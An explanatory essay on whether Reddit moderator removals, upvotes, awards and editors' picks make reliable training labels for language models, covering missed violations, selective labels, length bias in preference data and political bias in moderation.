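When a moderator removes a Reddit comment, its text disappears from public view, so researchers have to save it beforehand. For *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019) ran a program from May 2016 to March 2017 that saved public comments as people posted them, then looked up each one again after 24 hours. If the text had changed to "[removed]", a moderator or administrator had taken the comment down. Reddit uses a different marker when people delete their own comments. The program then used the removed comment's ID to find the original text in its log.

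This gave them 4,605,947 comments. They discarded 101,502 messages written by Automod, Reddit's rule-based moderation tool, mostly warnings to users whose comments it had removed. They also discarded 1,051,623 replies to removed comments, because moderators had told them that removing a comment sometimes automatically removes all its replies, so a polite reply to an insult could have been removed too. After leaving out non-English subreddits and those with fewer than 5,000 removed comments, they had 2,831,664 comments from 100 subreddits.

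The 24-hour check catches most removals, but it misses later reversals by moderators. Reversals are common elsewhere. Agence Europe reported European Commission figures showing that platforms overturned 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions users contested over two years. People presumably contest the decisions that seem most wrong to them, so the error rate across all decisions is probably much lower.

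The corpus does not include the reason for any removal. To find out which rules many communities share, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert trained a separate classifier for each of the 100 subreddits, using that subreddit's removed comments and an equal number of comments that had stayed up. They then ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers to predict whether each subreddit would have removed it. If at least 85 classifiers predicted removal, they counted the comment as breaking a norm that most of Reddit shares.

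Next, they used a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they have in common, to sort these comments into ten topics. Three people read ten typical comments from each topic and named the norm they seemed to break. They arrived at eight norms, against:

- misogynistic slurs
- racist or homophobic hate speech
- personal attacks
- links to pornography
- verbal attacks on Reddit or particular subreddits
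- abusing or criticising moderators
- name-calling, or telling someone they are too sensitive
- opposing views about Donald Trump, where the forbidden side depends on the subreddit

Most of these would be reasonable rules for a chatbot, but two would not. A model that learned to avoid everything moderators remove would learn not to criticise the people in charge. The same comment about Trump could count as a violation in one subreddit and as ordinary conversation in another. Moderators' own politics may also affect where they draw the line. Pooling all the removals would teach a model that both praise and criticism of Trump are wrong, or that the subject is dangerous.

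The 85-of-100 rule also measures agreement among classifiers, not among moderators. The classifiers average over a comment's words and short phrases, so a comment that quotes a slur to condemn it can look much like one that uses it as an insult. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert also published more than 40,000 removed comments labelled by norm. The topic model assigned those labels by choosing the comments that best fitted each topic, and nobody checked the labels one by one.

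### How many violations stay up

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) wanted to measure how much moderators miss. They used the same removal corpus, but with 97 subreddits, because Reddit no longer hosted the other three. They trained new classifiers and took 5,000 comments from each subreddit that were still up. They counted a comment as suspicious if at least 80 of the 97 classifiers predicted that moderators would remove it. Crowd workers who had passed a test then judged a sample of the suspicious comments against the eight norms, with three workers per comment. One of the researchers checked a sample of the comments that weren't counted as suspicious and found violations in about 1%.

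In one round of calculations for r/videos, the classifiers marked 25% of comments as suspicious, and about a fifth of those, or 5% of all comments, broke a norm. Of the remaining 75%, 1% broke a norm, which adds 0.75% for a total of nearly 6%. Park and colleagues repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data to measure how much the result could vary by chance. Across all 97 subreddits, 6.25% of the comments still up in 2016–17 broke at least one norm, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4% to 7.1%. In December 2020 the figure was 4.28%.

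They also had workers judge a sample of removed comments, and used the results to estimate that moderators caught 4.86% of violations in 2016–17 and 10.54% in 2020.

Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 comments from 2016–17, and about 6,390 of them break a shared norm. Moderators removed 311 of these and left 6,079 up. If every comment left up is labelled acceptable, about 6% of the comments with that label are violations, but 95% of all violations are mislabelled.

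The removed comments are a mixture too. The 97 subreddits had about 253 million comments in the period, and the removal corpus has 2.8 million, or roughly 1,100 for every 100,000. If 311 of those 1,100 broke a shared norm, about seven in ten did not. This estimate is rough, partly because the corpus leaves out replies that disappeared with their parents. Many of the others probably broke local rules. For example, r/science removes comments that don't focus on the science itself. By these figures, violations are still more than four times as common among removed comments as among kept ones, so a classifier can learn something from the difference.

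Communities may have accepted some of the comments that Park and colleagues counted as missed violations. Political subreddits may accept inflammatory claims, and adult ones may welcome pornographic links. But when the researchers left out the 17 political and adult subreddits, violations still made up 5.26% of the comments that stayed up. The crowd workers read each comment without the surrounding conversation, so they would have missed insults that only make sense in context.

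Filtering by votes wouldn't remove most of these comments either. The violations that stayed up in 2016–17 had an average score of 7.3, compared with 10.3 for comments in general. Many would meet the minimum score of 2 in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset.

Twitter's record was no better for hate speech. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company. Five months later, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets had gone, and users may have deleted some of those themselves. Hateful tweets were only slightly more likely to disappear than others, and violent tweets were no more likely to. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. A model trained on Twitter's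 removals would have learned to recognise scams and pornography, but little about hate speech.

### Learning from incomplete labels

Statisticians call this a selective labels problem. A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan, so it has no repayment records for the people it turned away. Similarly, a site has a moderator's verdict only on content that a moderator reviewed. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the new records have the same gap.

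The most direct solution is to have people label a random sample of comments, whether or not a moderator acted on them. When violations are rare, people must label many comments to find enough of them, so Park and colleagues used classifiers to choose most of the comments for people to read. Another option, which takes less labeling, is to draw "acceptable" examples from communities that moderators watch closely. In 2016–17, violations made up 0.9% of the comments still up on r/AskHistorians, but 14.5% on r/politics. Subreddits with more moderators per comment also had fewer violations. But the acceptable examples would then come mostly from a few strict communities, and a model might learn that only their way of writing is acceptable.

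Another approach is to stop treating kept comments as approved. Learning from positive and unlabelled data, or PU learning, treats removed comments as known violations and everything else as unlabelled. In its simplest form, it assumes that moderators catch every kind of violation at the same rate, c:

P(removed, given the text) = c × P(violation, given the text)

A developer trains an ordinary classifier to predict removals, then divides its output by c. If c is 4.86%, a comment with a 2% chance of removal has about a 41% chance of being a violation. Dividing every output by the same constant doesn't change the order of the comments, so if the assumption holds, the classifier ranks them correctly even without the correction.

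Park and colleagues' results show that the assumption doesn't hold on Reddit. The table shows estimates for comments that certainly break a norm, assuming that the classifier has learned the removal rates perfectly. After the correction, every estimate should be 1.

| Violation | Share removed, 2016–17 | Estimate after dividing by 4.86% |
|---|---|---|
| Links to pornography | 34.53% | 7.1 |
| Abusing or criticising moderators | 26.17% | 5.4 |
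| Telling someone they are too sensitive | 12.87% | 2.6 |
| Inflammatory political claims | 4.30% | 0.88 |
| Misogynistic or vulgar slurs | 4.13% | 0.85 |

A probability above 1 is impossible, and the ranking is also wrong, because the classifier would score criticism of moderators about six times as high as a misogynistic slur. Automatic filters can recognise pornographic links by their addresses, which may explain part of the difference. Using a separate c for each norm would help, but estimating those rates requires a sample labelled by people, which PU learning was supposed to avoid. The method also assumes that every removed comment is a violation of the kind the model should learn. If most removals enforce local rules, the model will learn those rules too.

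Wikipedia has used models trained partly on reverts for years, under more favourable conditions. The scoring service ORES normally relies on labels from volunteers, but for wikis without enough labels it has offered simpler models that predict whether an edit will be reverted. The multilingual system from 2023 also learns from reverts. Editors can use these scores to decide which recent changes to check first. A false alarm then wastes some of a volunteer's time, but the edit stays unless someone decides to undo it.

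In the Wikidata review described earlier, the edits left in place were about as contaminated as the comments left up on Reddit. But nearly all the reverted edits were damaging, while only about three in ten removed Reddit comments seem to have broken a shared norm. An editor can also compare the page before and after an edit, and every edit is supposed to improve the page.

But using the scores changes the next model's training data. If editors mostly check high-scoring edits, they will find and revert more damage there, while damage in low-scoring edits stays in place and looks acceptable. A model retrained on those reverts will be even more confident in the first model's mistakes. Checking some edits at random would reveal those mistakes.

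### Why a removed comment and a kept one seldom make a clean pair

One problem with making preference pairs by matching each removed comment with one that stayed up is that the two usually respond to different prompts. Suppose a moderator removes "only an idiot would buy that pan" from a thread about frying pans, while advice on sourdough stays up in another thread. A model trained on that pair might learn to be polite or to talk about bread. The Bradley–Terry formula compares two responses to the same prompt, so a better match would be another reply to the same comment. Finding one is difficult with the published corpus, because Chandrasekharan and Gilbert didn't link the removed comments to their authors or subreddits, to protect people who had not agreed to appear in a research dataset.

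Reddit's removal corpus includes the text but not the reasons for removal, so even two replies to the same comment can make a misleading pair. A correct and helpful answer might have been removed because it contained a link that the subreddit forbids. Pairing it with a vague answer that stayed up would train the model to prefer vagueness. The EU database, which gained 630 million records from the eight platforms in the second half of 2025, includes the stated grounds for each action but not the text or any way to find it.

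Automatic rules also complicate the labels, because Automod makes most of the removals credited to Reddit's moderators. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert dropped the messages Automod wrote, but they don't describe separating the comments it removed from those a person removed. A rule might remove every comment from a new account, whatever the comment says. Reports can be automatic too. Discourse (2026), which makes forum software, counted 2,216 items flagged by users and 1,648 flagged by automation on its own support forum in 2025.

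Filtering out the automatic decisions requires records that identify them reliably, and the records in the EU's database often don't. Trujillo and colleagues found that X marked nearly all its actions as not automated, though it took them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their published reports but marked no actions in the database as fully automated.

A developer would need two replies to the same comment to make a clean preference pair, one that a person removed for a stated reason and one that a moderator read and decided to keep. Reddit's public data do not include the reason for a removal or whether a moderator read the reply that stayed up.

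## What do upvotes and editors' picks reward?

Upvotes and editors' picks are better evidence of what a community likes than a moderator's decision to leave a comment up, which shows only that the comment was acceptable. But votes and picks don't record why people liked a comment. Researchers have tried to find out by examining popular comments and by asking members and moderators what they value.

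### The qualities of highly upvoted comments

In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024), Goyal, Lambert and colleagues studied 16,000 popular comments from 80 of the 100 subreddits in the removal corpus. From each subreddit they took 100 comments from 2016–17 and 100 from 2022, all with scores in that subreddit's top 5%. They excluded comments by moderators and known bots.

The researchers gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, each reply, the comment it responded to and a description of the subreddit. They told the model that the reply had received many upvotes and asked for one to three keywords that might explain why. The model could answer "N/A" if the reply should have been downvoted. One of the study's examples of nostalgia comes from an exchange about the game RuneScape. A user wrote that the game used to be wonderfully immersive and that they hated adult life, and the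 popular reply came from someone who missed the feeling of playing it as a kid.

GPT-4o produced 249 different keywords for the 2016 comments and 393 for the 2022 comments. A program grouped similar keywords, GPT-4o named the groups, and the researchers corrected them by hand. This left 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022, counting "N/A" as a value in each year.

| Share of the 80 subreddits | Values in 2016 | Values in 2022 | Examples |
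|---|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 3 | 2 | Humour, being relatable; also conciseness in 2016 |
| Between 25% and 75% | 13 | 20 | Helpfulness, respect, nostalgia, clarity |
| At most 25% | 47 | 49 | Expertise, inclusivity, strategic thinking |

Humour appeared in every subreddit in 2016, and in every one except r/legaladvice in 2022. GPT-4o found it in 51% of the earlier comments and 34% of the later ones. Accuracy was among the least widely shared values in 2016 but was in the middle group by 2022. Some differences between subreddits match the rules that moderators enforce. For example, r/legaladvice and r/science both discourage personal anecdotes, and the value "personal" did not appear in either.

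Two people checked 160 of the later comments and judged that 77% of the qualities GPT-4o had listed were present. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They disagreed most about what counts as "relatable", and without that quality alpha rose to 0.73. The researchers repeated the extraction with Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and got much the same lists.

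These checks suggest that the qualities were present, but they don't show that they earned the upvotes. GPT-4o was told that every comment was popular and had no unpopular ones for comparison. If half of all Reddit comments were jokes, about half of the popular ones would be jokes too, even if voters didn't care about humour.

GPT-4o's training may also have affected the lists. The model answered "N/A" for 135 comments, most often because of offensive language (58) or a personal attack (25), although voters had put all of them in their subreddit's top 5%. Goyal and colleagues suggest that RLHF has made such models less likely to describe controversial content favourably. Fewer than 1% of the comments received this answer, but GPT-4o may have labelled other cruel jokes as "humour".

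Existing tools for finding good comments mostly look for prosocial behaviour, meaning consideration or support for others. The researchers combined measures of supportiveness, agreement and politeness into one score, and called a comment highly prosocial if it scored more than one standard deviation above average. Highly prosocial comments made up at least a quarter of the comments showing a value for only 14 of the 64 values in 2016 and 10 of the 72 in 2022.

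Even a quarter is a low threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of all comments are highly prosocial, so a value unrelated to prosociality would also reach about 16%. Humour was below 10% in 2016.

In another test, Goyal and colleagues compared popular comments with less popular ones. They sampled up to 2,500 comments from each subreddit's top 5% and an equal number from its bottom 70%. Prosociality made a statistically significant difference in many subreddits. Unexpectedly, more prosocial comments were less likely to be popular in 76% of those subreddits in 2016 and 82% in 2022. The relationship was strongly positive in a few subreddits, including r/science and r/aww (where people share pictures of cute animals).

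### What members and moderators say they want

Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2021), in *Making Online Communities 'Better'*, asked 212 Reddit users what they liked about their subreddits and what they would change. The answers covered 627 subreddits and contained 1,481 statements. Nearly half concerned the quality of the content. Of these, 293 were personal preferences, such as liking memes or wanting fewer news articles, and 247 were about education or entertainment. Only 40 statements concerned trust, including 18 about whether the content was trustworthy.

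The sample was small, and people chose whether to take part, a weakness that *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) also notes. People may also rarely mention what they take for granted. In *What Makes Online Communities 'Better'?*, Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022) therefore asked 2,769 users to rank nine values for their subreddits. Quality came first again, but trust was third, just behind variety. The ranking depended heavily on the kind of community. On an eight-point scale, news communities rated trust 2.62 points more important than meme communities did.

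Moderators seem to care more about how members treat each other. In 2024, Charlotte Lambert, Choi and Chandrasekharan published a survey of 115 Reddit moderators about what they wanted to encourage. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2025) reports that 46% mentioned prosocial behaviour, about 36% quality and about 23% participation.

The values that GPT-4o found in popular comments match 14 of the 21 attributes on the moderators' list and 11 of the 29 subcategories from the 2021 survey of members, or 11 of 18 excluding those that nobody could detect from one comment alone, such as community size. A match means only that a quality appears on both lists. Moderators mentioned prosocial behaviour more than anything else, yet in most of the subreddits where it made a clear difference, more prosocial comments did worse. A model trained on votes could learn something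 different from what the moderators of the same communities hope to encourage.

### Clarity, confidence and length

*The Language of Approval* examines how a post's wording affects its reception. Goyal and colleagues took posts from 100 subreddits between May and September 2020 and compared those in the top quarter of their subreddit's monthly scores with posts from the same day in the bottom half. They adjusted for the time of posting and the poster's record, including account age and earlier scores.

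The results are odds ratios, which show how the odds of a high score change when a quality increases by one standard deviation. Readability had a ratio of 1.40. The comparison included three low-scoring posts for every high-scoring one, so a typical post had a 25% chance of being high-scoring, and a one-standard-deviation increase in readability would raise that to about 32%. Posts that invited a broad discussion did better than narrow requests for help, with a ratio of 1.43. Posts made up largely of questions did badly, with a ratio of 0.71.

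The ratio was 0.95 for toxic language and 0.97 for tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". Both effects are small, but the second is unwelcome to a developer who wants a model to admit uncertainty. New accounts also did slightly worse than established ones after these adjustments, with a ratio of 0.94.

The researchers treat these effects as causal on the strong assumption that they have accounted for everything that influences both the wording and the score. Well-informed people may write more clearly, for example, and the study doesn't measure whether a post is correct. The results also concern posts, whereas most preference pairs from Reddit consist of comments, and voters who ignore a request for help may still upvote a good answer to it.

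For comments, length is an obvious thing to check. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, measured how much a small language model, T5-base, could learn about the labels in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset from length alone. They used a quantity called usable information:

usable information = H(label) − H(label, given the input)

H is the model's average uncertainty, measured in bits. If the two comments are equally likely to be preferred, a model that hasn't seen them has 1 bit of uncertainty. If it gives the preferred comment a 75% chance after reading both, 0.415 bits remain, so it has gained 0.585 bits of information.

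| What T5-base received | Usable information in SHP |
|---|---|
| The full text of the pair | 0.117 bits |
| Only the difference in length | 0.066 bits |
| The text, with the shorter comment repeated to equal length | 0.031 bits |
| The full text, beyond what the length difference already gave | 0.069 bits |

All of these numbers are small. The 0.117 bits from the full text are roughly equivalent to giving the preferred comment a 54% chance in every pair instead of 50%. The difference in length alone provided more than half as much information as the full text. It was less useful in Anthropic's crowdsourced helpfulness data, where it provided 0.037 bits. Word rarity gave the model almost no information across SHP as a whole, though it was informative in some technical subreddits, such as askscience.

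T5-base predicts preferences poorly, and the larger SteamSHP models, which pick the preferred comment more than 70% of the time, probably use more of the content. But length still affected Mistral-7B, a larger model than T5-base, when Zhang and colleagues trained it on SHP with DPO. Leaving out pairs in which one comment was more than twice as long as the other reduced its average answer from 109 words to 57 and barely lowered its accuracy at predicting preferences.

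This seems to conflict with the GPT-4o study's finding that popular comments are concise. One explanation is that SHP comes mainly from subreddits where people ask for help, and a useful answer to a legal question may need several paragraphs. Another is that most Reddit comments are short, so many popular ones will be short whether or not voters prefer short comments. The GPT-4o study had no unpopular comments for comparison, so its results are consistent with either explanation.

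Scores depend on circumstances as well as text. A member of r/SampleSize, where people recruit participants for surveys, told Weld and colleagues that a post needs careful timing or it will get buried. Ten other statements in the same survey were complaints about voting, particularly about people who use the downvote as a "disagree button". Word counts can't measure voting based on agreement well. In the 2020 posts, words of assent such as "agree" and "OK" had an odds ratio of only 1.02, but a post can express opinions that a subreddit favors without using any of those words.

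### How editors and moderators choose

Popular opinions have less of an advantage in New York Times picks, because moderators want the picks to reflect the range of a discussion. If 80% of an article's readers support a new tax, the comments with the most recommendations will probably support it too. A moderator who has already picked two of those comments might next choose a thoughtful objection with 30 recommendations over another supportive comment with 400. The objection would then be the preferred response in a dataset built from picks but the rejected one in a dataset built from recommendations.

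The Times displays its picks prominently, so a pick may get more recommendations simply because more people see it. A fair measure of the overlap between picks and votes would use the number of recommendations each comment had when the moderator chose it, which final totals don't show.

Picks may also change what people write. *The Language of Approval* cites research by Wang and Diakopoulos, who found that commenters at the Times wrote better and more often after the newspaper introduced a badge for good comments. The effect was especially strong for newcomers. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* describes a way to bring something similar to Reddit, by adding positive feedback to the queue where moderators already review content. But its measure of desirable content is based on vote scores. If moderators chose mainly from what such a system suggested, their picks would agree with the votes partly because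 the votes determined the suggestions.

Reddit moderators can highlight good contributions, for example by pinning a post to the top of the subreddit. Some also upvote or buy awards for contributions they want to encourage, according to research cited in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024). Since votes are anonymous, a dataset can't separate moderators' upvotes from everyone else's. A "best of" list compiled by moderators would make their choices visible, but its meaning would depend on whether they were picking, say, the funniest comments or the best-sourced answers.

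Wikipedia has much more explicit criteria for its featured articles, which must be well written, comprehensive, well researched, neutral and stable, among other requirements. An editor nominates an article, other editors review it against the criteria, and a coordinator decides whether they have reached a consensus. The nominator can improve the article in response to objections during the review. Only about one in a thousand articles on English Wikipedia is featured.

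Readers can't upvote Wikipedia articles, so there is no score to compare with editors' decisions about which articles to feature. If a developer pairs a featured article on a volcano with an ordinary one on a footballer, the two differ in subject as well as quality, which limits what a model can learn from the comparison. Versions of the volcano article from before and after its review would make a better pair, though the later version may also be longer.

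Reddit's paid awards fall between votes and picks. Any user could give one, but awards cost money, so people gave them sparingly. Goyal and colleagues compared awards, and a rarer form called gold, with high scores. A dash means they found no statistically significant effect.

| Quality of the post | High score | Award | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invites broad discussion | 1.43 | 1.15 | – |
| Readability | 1.40 | – | – |
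| Share of questions | 0.71 | 0.81 | – |
| Tentative words | 0.97 | 0.98 | – |
| Adverbs, such as "very" | 1.05 | 0.98 | – |
| Words about money | – | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Words about sadness | 1.01 | – | 1.06 |
| Words about power | – | – | 0.94 |

Scores and awards partly agree, but only scores show a clear link with readability, and adverbs are a small advantage for scores but a small disadvantage for awards. The dashes in the gold column are weaker evidence of a difference because gold was rare, which left only 54,000 posts for that comparison, against 813,000 for scores. Even so, people who pay to reward a post don't seem to look for exactly the same things as people who vote.

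### Does "upvoted" mean helpful, true or good?

Whether upvotes indicate helpfulness depends on the community. GPT-4o found helpfulness in the popular comments of at least a quarter of the subreddits in both years, but far from all. Inferring helpfulness from upvotes is more reasonable for the question-and-answer subreddits in SHP than for r/funny, but even in those subreddits a comment can score well without answering the question, as the one about raspberry stains did.

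Upvotes don't reliably identify good comments. Voters put insults and racist jokes in the top 5% of some subreddits, and in many places more considerate comments scored lower. Often this may just mean that people enjoy banter. But for a developer who wants a polite assistant, a high score in those subreddits is poor evidence that an answer is suitable.

Truth is the hardest of the three to infer from votes, because voters often can't check what they read. One member of r/MachineLearning told Weld and colleagues that anonymity made it difficult to know who was qualified to speak. Clear, confident writing can win votes whether or not it is correct, and in later experiments, training on karma made models less truthful.

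Upvotes can reward false history, as they did on r/AskHistorians. *Towards Intersectional Moderation* (Gilbert, 2023) describes how the subreddit's founder, a libertarian, started it in 2011 with very little moderation. Members initially encouraged each other to give thorough answers. As the subreddit grew, users began to upvote Holocaust denial and the Lost Cause, a myth that romanticises the Confederacy and plays down slavery's role in the American Civil War. The moderators responded with much stricter rules. Answers must now be in-depth and comprehensive, and writers must provide sources if asked.

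Under those rules, an upvote is better evidence. Moderators remove answers that don't meet the standard, so readers mostly choose among answers that do. As described earlier, violations of Reddit's shared norms were also far rarer among the comments left up on r/AskHistorians than on r/politics. Its readers may be no better at judging history than those who upvoted the myths. GPT-4o found humour among the popular comments there too, but a funny answer still has to meet the moderators' standard.

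r/AskHistorians offers the best case for treating popular answers as accurate, but that case depends mostly on its moderators. SHP includes preference pairs from the subreddit, but both comments in a pair have normally survived moderation, so the votes show which of two acceptable answers readers preferred. To learn the difference between sound history and a popular myth, a model would also need the answers that moderators removed and the reasons for removing them.

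## Whose judgments are in the data?

r/AskHistorians relies on its moderators to keep out popular myths, and any subreddit's removals reflect the judgment of whoever moderates it. Votes come from more people, but Reddit doesn't publish who cast them. Neither group is a random sample of the community, so a model trained on their decisions may learn the views of a small part of it.

### How moderators get the job

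A subreddit's creator becomes its first moderator. Among the founders surveyed for *How founder motivations, goals, and actions influence early trajectories of online communities* (2024), 57% were moderating on Reddit for the first time, and 38% had created a subreddit before.

Existing moderators then choose new ones. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (Weld, Leibmann and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed who had moderated the 10,000 largest subreddits and when they joined. Some teams recruit publicly by asking for applications or nominations, or by holding an election. Others invite someone privately or accept an offer of help, which is more common in small communities. Small teams also tend to take on beginners. Of the moderators who joined teams of fewer than 10, 74% had no previous experience, while 94% of those who joined teams of more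 than 100 had at least two years.

New moderators often get little training. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, cite interviews in which one moderator recalled being told to "do whatever you feel makes the [community] better". A removal can therefore mean something different when the moderators change. In *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019), one moderator said the team had not been actively enforcing the rules, so it had to recruit new moderators, who managed the subreddit much more actively. A dataset covering both periods would label some comments acceptable only because the earlier team did not actively enforce the rules.

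Members have more say on some other sites. Stack Exchange communities elect their moderators, and editors of the English Wikipedia choose administrators through an open discussion or a secret ballot. Wikipedia's reverts also come from a wider group than Reddit's removals, since almost any editor can undo an edit.

### Few moderators and unknown voters

r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, had 19 moderators when Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, studied it. The researchers collected 441,000 comments in less than three months, or about 23,000 per moderator. With that much to read, moderators depend on users to report the comments that need attention.

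Surveys suggest that Reddit's moderators are mostly men around 30. The 620 moderators in *Governing for Free* (2022) had an average age of 31, and 71% identified as male. Among the founders who gave their gender, 73% were men. Founders were also younger and more male than Reddit's users overall. These figures are rough because people chose whether to respond. *Governing for Free* also discarded 1,649 of its 2,269 responses, some of which probably came from bots trying to enter a prize draw.

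Many moderators work in several communities. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 moderators who together oversaw more than 400 subreddits, an average of nearly four each, or more if some of them shared a subreddit. Removals from 100 subreddits may therefore reflect the judgments of far fewer than 100 independent teams, and a rule that seems common across Reddit may partly reflect the same people applying it in different places.

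Less is known about voters. In the survey for *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), Reddit users rated their likelihood of upvoting an opinion at 5.5 out of 7 on average, and their likelihood of sharing one at 3.9. Voters may therefore include members who rarely comment. But the survey measured how likely people thought they were to vote, not whether they did, and a comment's score doesn't show how many readers saw it but didn't vote.

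Differences in who votes can look like differences in preference. Suppose 10,000 people read two answers and half prefer each one. If 4% of those who prefer answer A upvote it, and 2% of those who prefer answer B upvote it, A gets 200 votes and B gets 100. The pair would pass a filter requiring a two-to-one ratio, and the vote-based formula from *VPO* would give A a label of 0.67. Collecting more votes from the same kinds of people wouldn't correct this.

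### Do moderators remove more from the other side?

Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, looked for political bias in Reddit removals. They estimated political leanings by analyzing both language and networks, and applied this method to removed comments from 1.2 million users. Moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that differed from their own political orientation.

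The study covered more than 100 communities and over 600 million comments, according to *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits* (Çıtak, 2024). On a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat), Çıtak gives an average of 58 for users and 62 for moderators, so moderators as a group were politically close to users. A moderator can still treat opponents unfairly in a community whose average member shares the moderator's views.

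Huang, Choi and Wan also matched users to estimate what happened after a removal. Users whose comments moderators had removed later posted less political speech in the same community. A training set would contain the original removal but nothing about the comments these users decided not to write. In the researchers' simulation, biased removals made echo chambers more intense.

One side could also have more removals because it breaks the rules more often. In *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* (Godfrey, 2024), Huang said that biased moderation was "not limited to any one side". That counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because if conservatives broke more rules everywhere, conservative moderators would also remove more from conservatives than from liberals.

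But people may behave worse among opponents. Someone who is friendly in a left-wing subreddit might go to a conservative one mainly to taunt its members, and a conservative might do the reverse. Moderators on both sides would then remove opponents' comments more often, even if they applied the rules fairly. Estimating a person's politics doesn't show whether a particular comment was an insult.

The rules can also be partisan, like the removal norm about Donald Trump. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert suggest that moderators remove comments that go against a subreddit's view of Trump because such comments can polarise a thread and drag it off topic. Moderators could remove them for that reason without finding the opinion abhorrent.

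### What a classifier learns from unequal removals

An invented example shows how much a modest bias could matter. Suppose two political sides each post 10,000 comments that are equally acceptable under the rules. Moderators remove 10% from their own side and 15% from the other. Because removed comments are a minority, a developer balances the data by keeping all 2,500 of them and drawing 2,500 at random from the 17,500 that stayed up.

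| | Moderators' own side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Kept | 9,000 | 8,500 |
| Kept comments in the balanced sample | about 1,286 | about 1,214 |
| Share removed, original data | 10% | 15% |
| Share removed, balanced data | 44% | 55% |

The odds of removal are 1,000/9,000, or 0.111, for the moderators' own side and 1,500/8,500, or 0.176, for the other. A classifier that predicts removal works with the logarithm of these odds, so it learns a penalty for the other side:

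log-odds penalty = ln(0.176/0.111) ≈ 0.46

Balancing divides the number of kept comments on both sides by seven. This changes both odds but not their ratio, so the penalty stays the same. But balancing can make the classifier's decisions worse. If the classifier had no other useful information and marked anything with a removal probability above 50%, it would mark every comment from the other side and none from the moderators' own. This could happen even if the developer never labelled anyone's politics, because the classifier could infer each commenter's side from slogans, politicians' names and favourite topics.

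Preference pairs have the same problem. If we pair one comment from each side and keep only the pairs where moderators removed exactly one of the two, the comment from the moderators' own side is preferred in 61% of them. In the Bradley–Terry model, that is a reward difference of 0.46.

The developer could balance removed and kept comments separately within each side, which would bring the penalty to zero. But that requires estimating each comment's politics. It would also hide any real difference in rule-breaking between the sides, so a model might learn to tolerate insults that are more common on one side.

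### Separating bias from rule-breaking

*Reasoning About Political Bias in Content Moderation* uses two formal criteria for political bias. Independence requires moderators to remove the same share of comments from each side. Separation requires them to treat comments equally if they are alike in whatever could justify removal, such as hate speech. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments from one side and 200 of 1,000 from the other break a rule, and moderators remove half of each side's violations and nothing else. The removal rates are 5% and 10%, which fails independence but satisfies separation. Separation is usually the better test for a developer who wants a model to learn the rules, but it requires a measure of rule-breaking that doesn't come from the moderators.

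Shen, Yoder and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, tried to construct one for Big Issues Debate, a political group on the knitting site Ravelry. Moderators there normally give a reason and cross out the offending part of a post, which leaves the text available. The researchers collected 350,376 posts from 2007 to 2017. They used the group's "agree" and "disagree" tags to identify users whose views were usually unpopular, most of whom were conservative.

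They then sorted sentences into ten kinds of speech act and found three that were more common in moderated posts, including snippy exclamations and challenges to other people's claims. At the same level of this risky language, users with unpopular views had 5.7 times the odds of being moderated.

Shen and colleagues nevertheless consider the effect small, with a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of 0.13. A small standardised difference and a large odds ratio can both be correct when moderation is rare. If moderators act on 2 of every 1,000 posts by majority users, odds 5.7 times as high mean they act on about 11 of every 1,000 posts by minority users. They would still leave most minority users' posts alone, but a classifier trained on the removals would learn a log-odds penalty of about 1.74, nearly four times the penalty in the invented example.

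The moderators may not be responsible for all of the disparity. Users flag posts before moderators judge them, and a large majority has more people who might want to flag the minority's posts. Moderators could judge every flagged post fairly and still miss more violations by the majority. The measure of risky language is also weak because the researchers chose the three speech acts for their association with moderation. If moderators disliked a harmless style of writing that was common among conservatives, the adjustment would count that dislike as a legitimate reason for removing posts.

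Experiments can avoid uneven flagging by showing people the comments directly. In one described by Nautilus, participants whose identity was closely tied to a political cause removed almost 30% of the comments that conflicted with their views and about 16% of those more in line with them. Other participants removed about 20% of both. This is good evidence that political commitment can bias decisions, but it doesn't show how many moderators are that committed.

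On Facebook, a source's record of spreading misinformation seems to explain part of the political difference. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) examined posts from news sources around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. It found no major partisan bias during the baseline period, but removals around the attack fell disproportionately on right-leaning pages. Sources known for misinformation received 66% of the engagement with removed posts and 28% of the engagement with posts that stayed up. However, the misinformation labels apply to sources, not individual posts, so they can't show whether each removal was justified.

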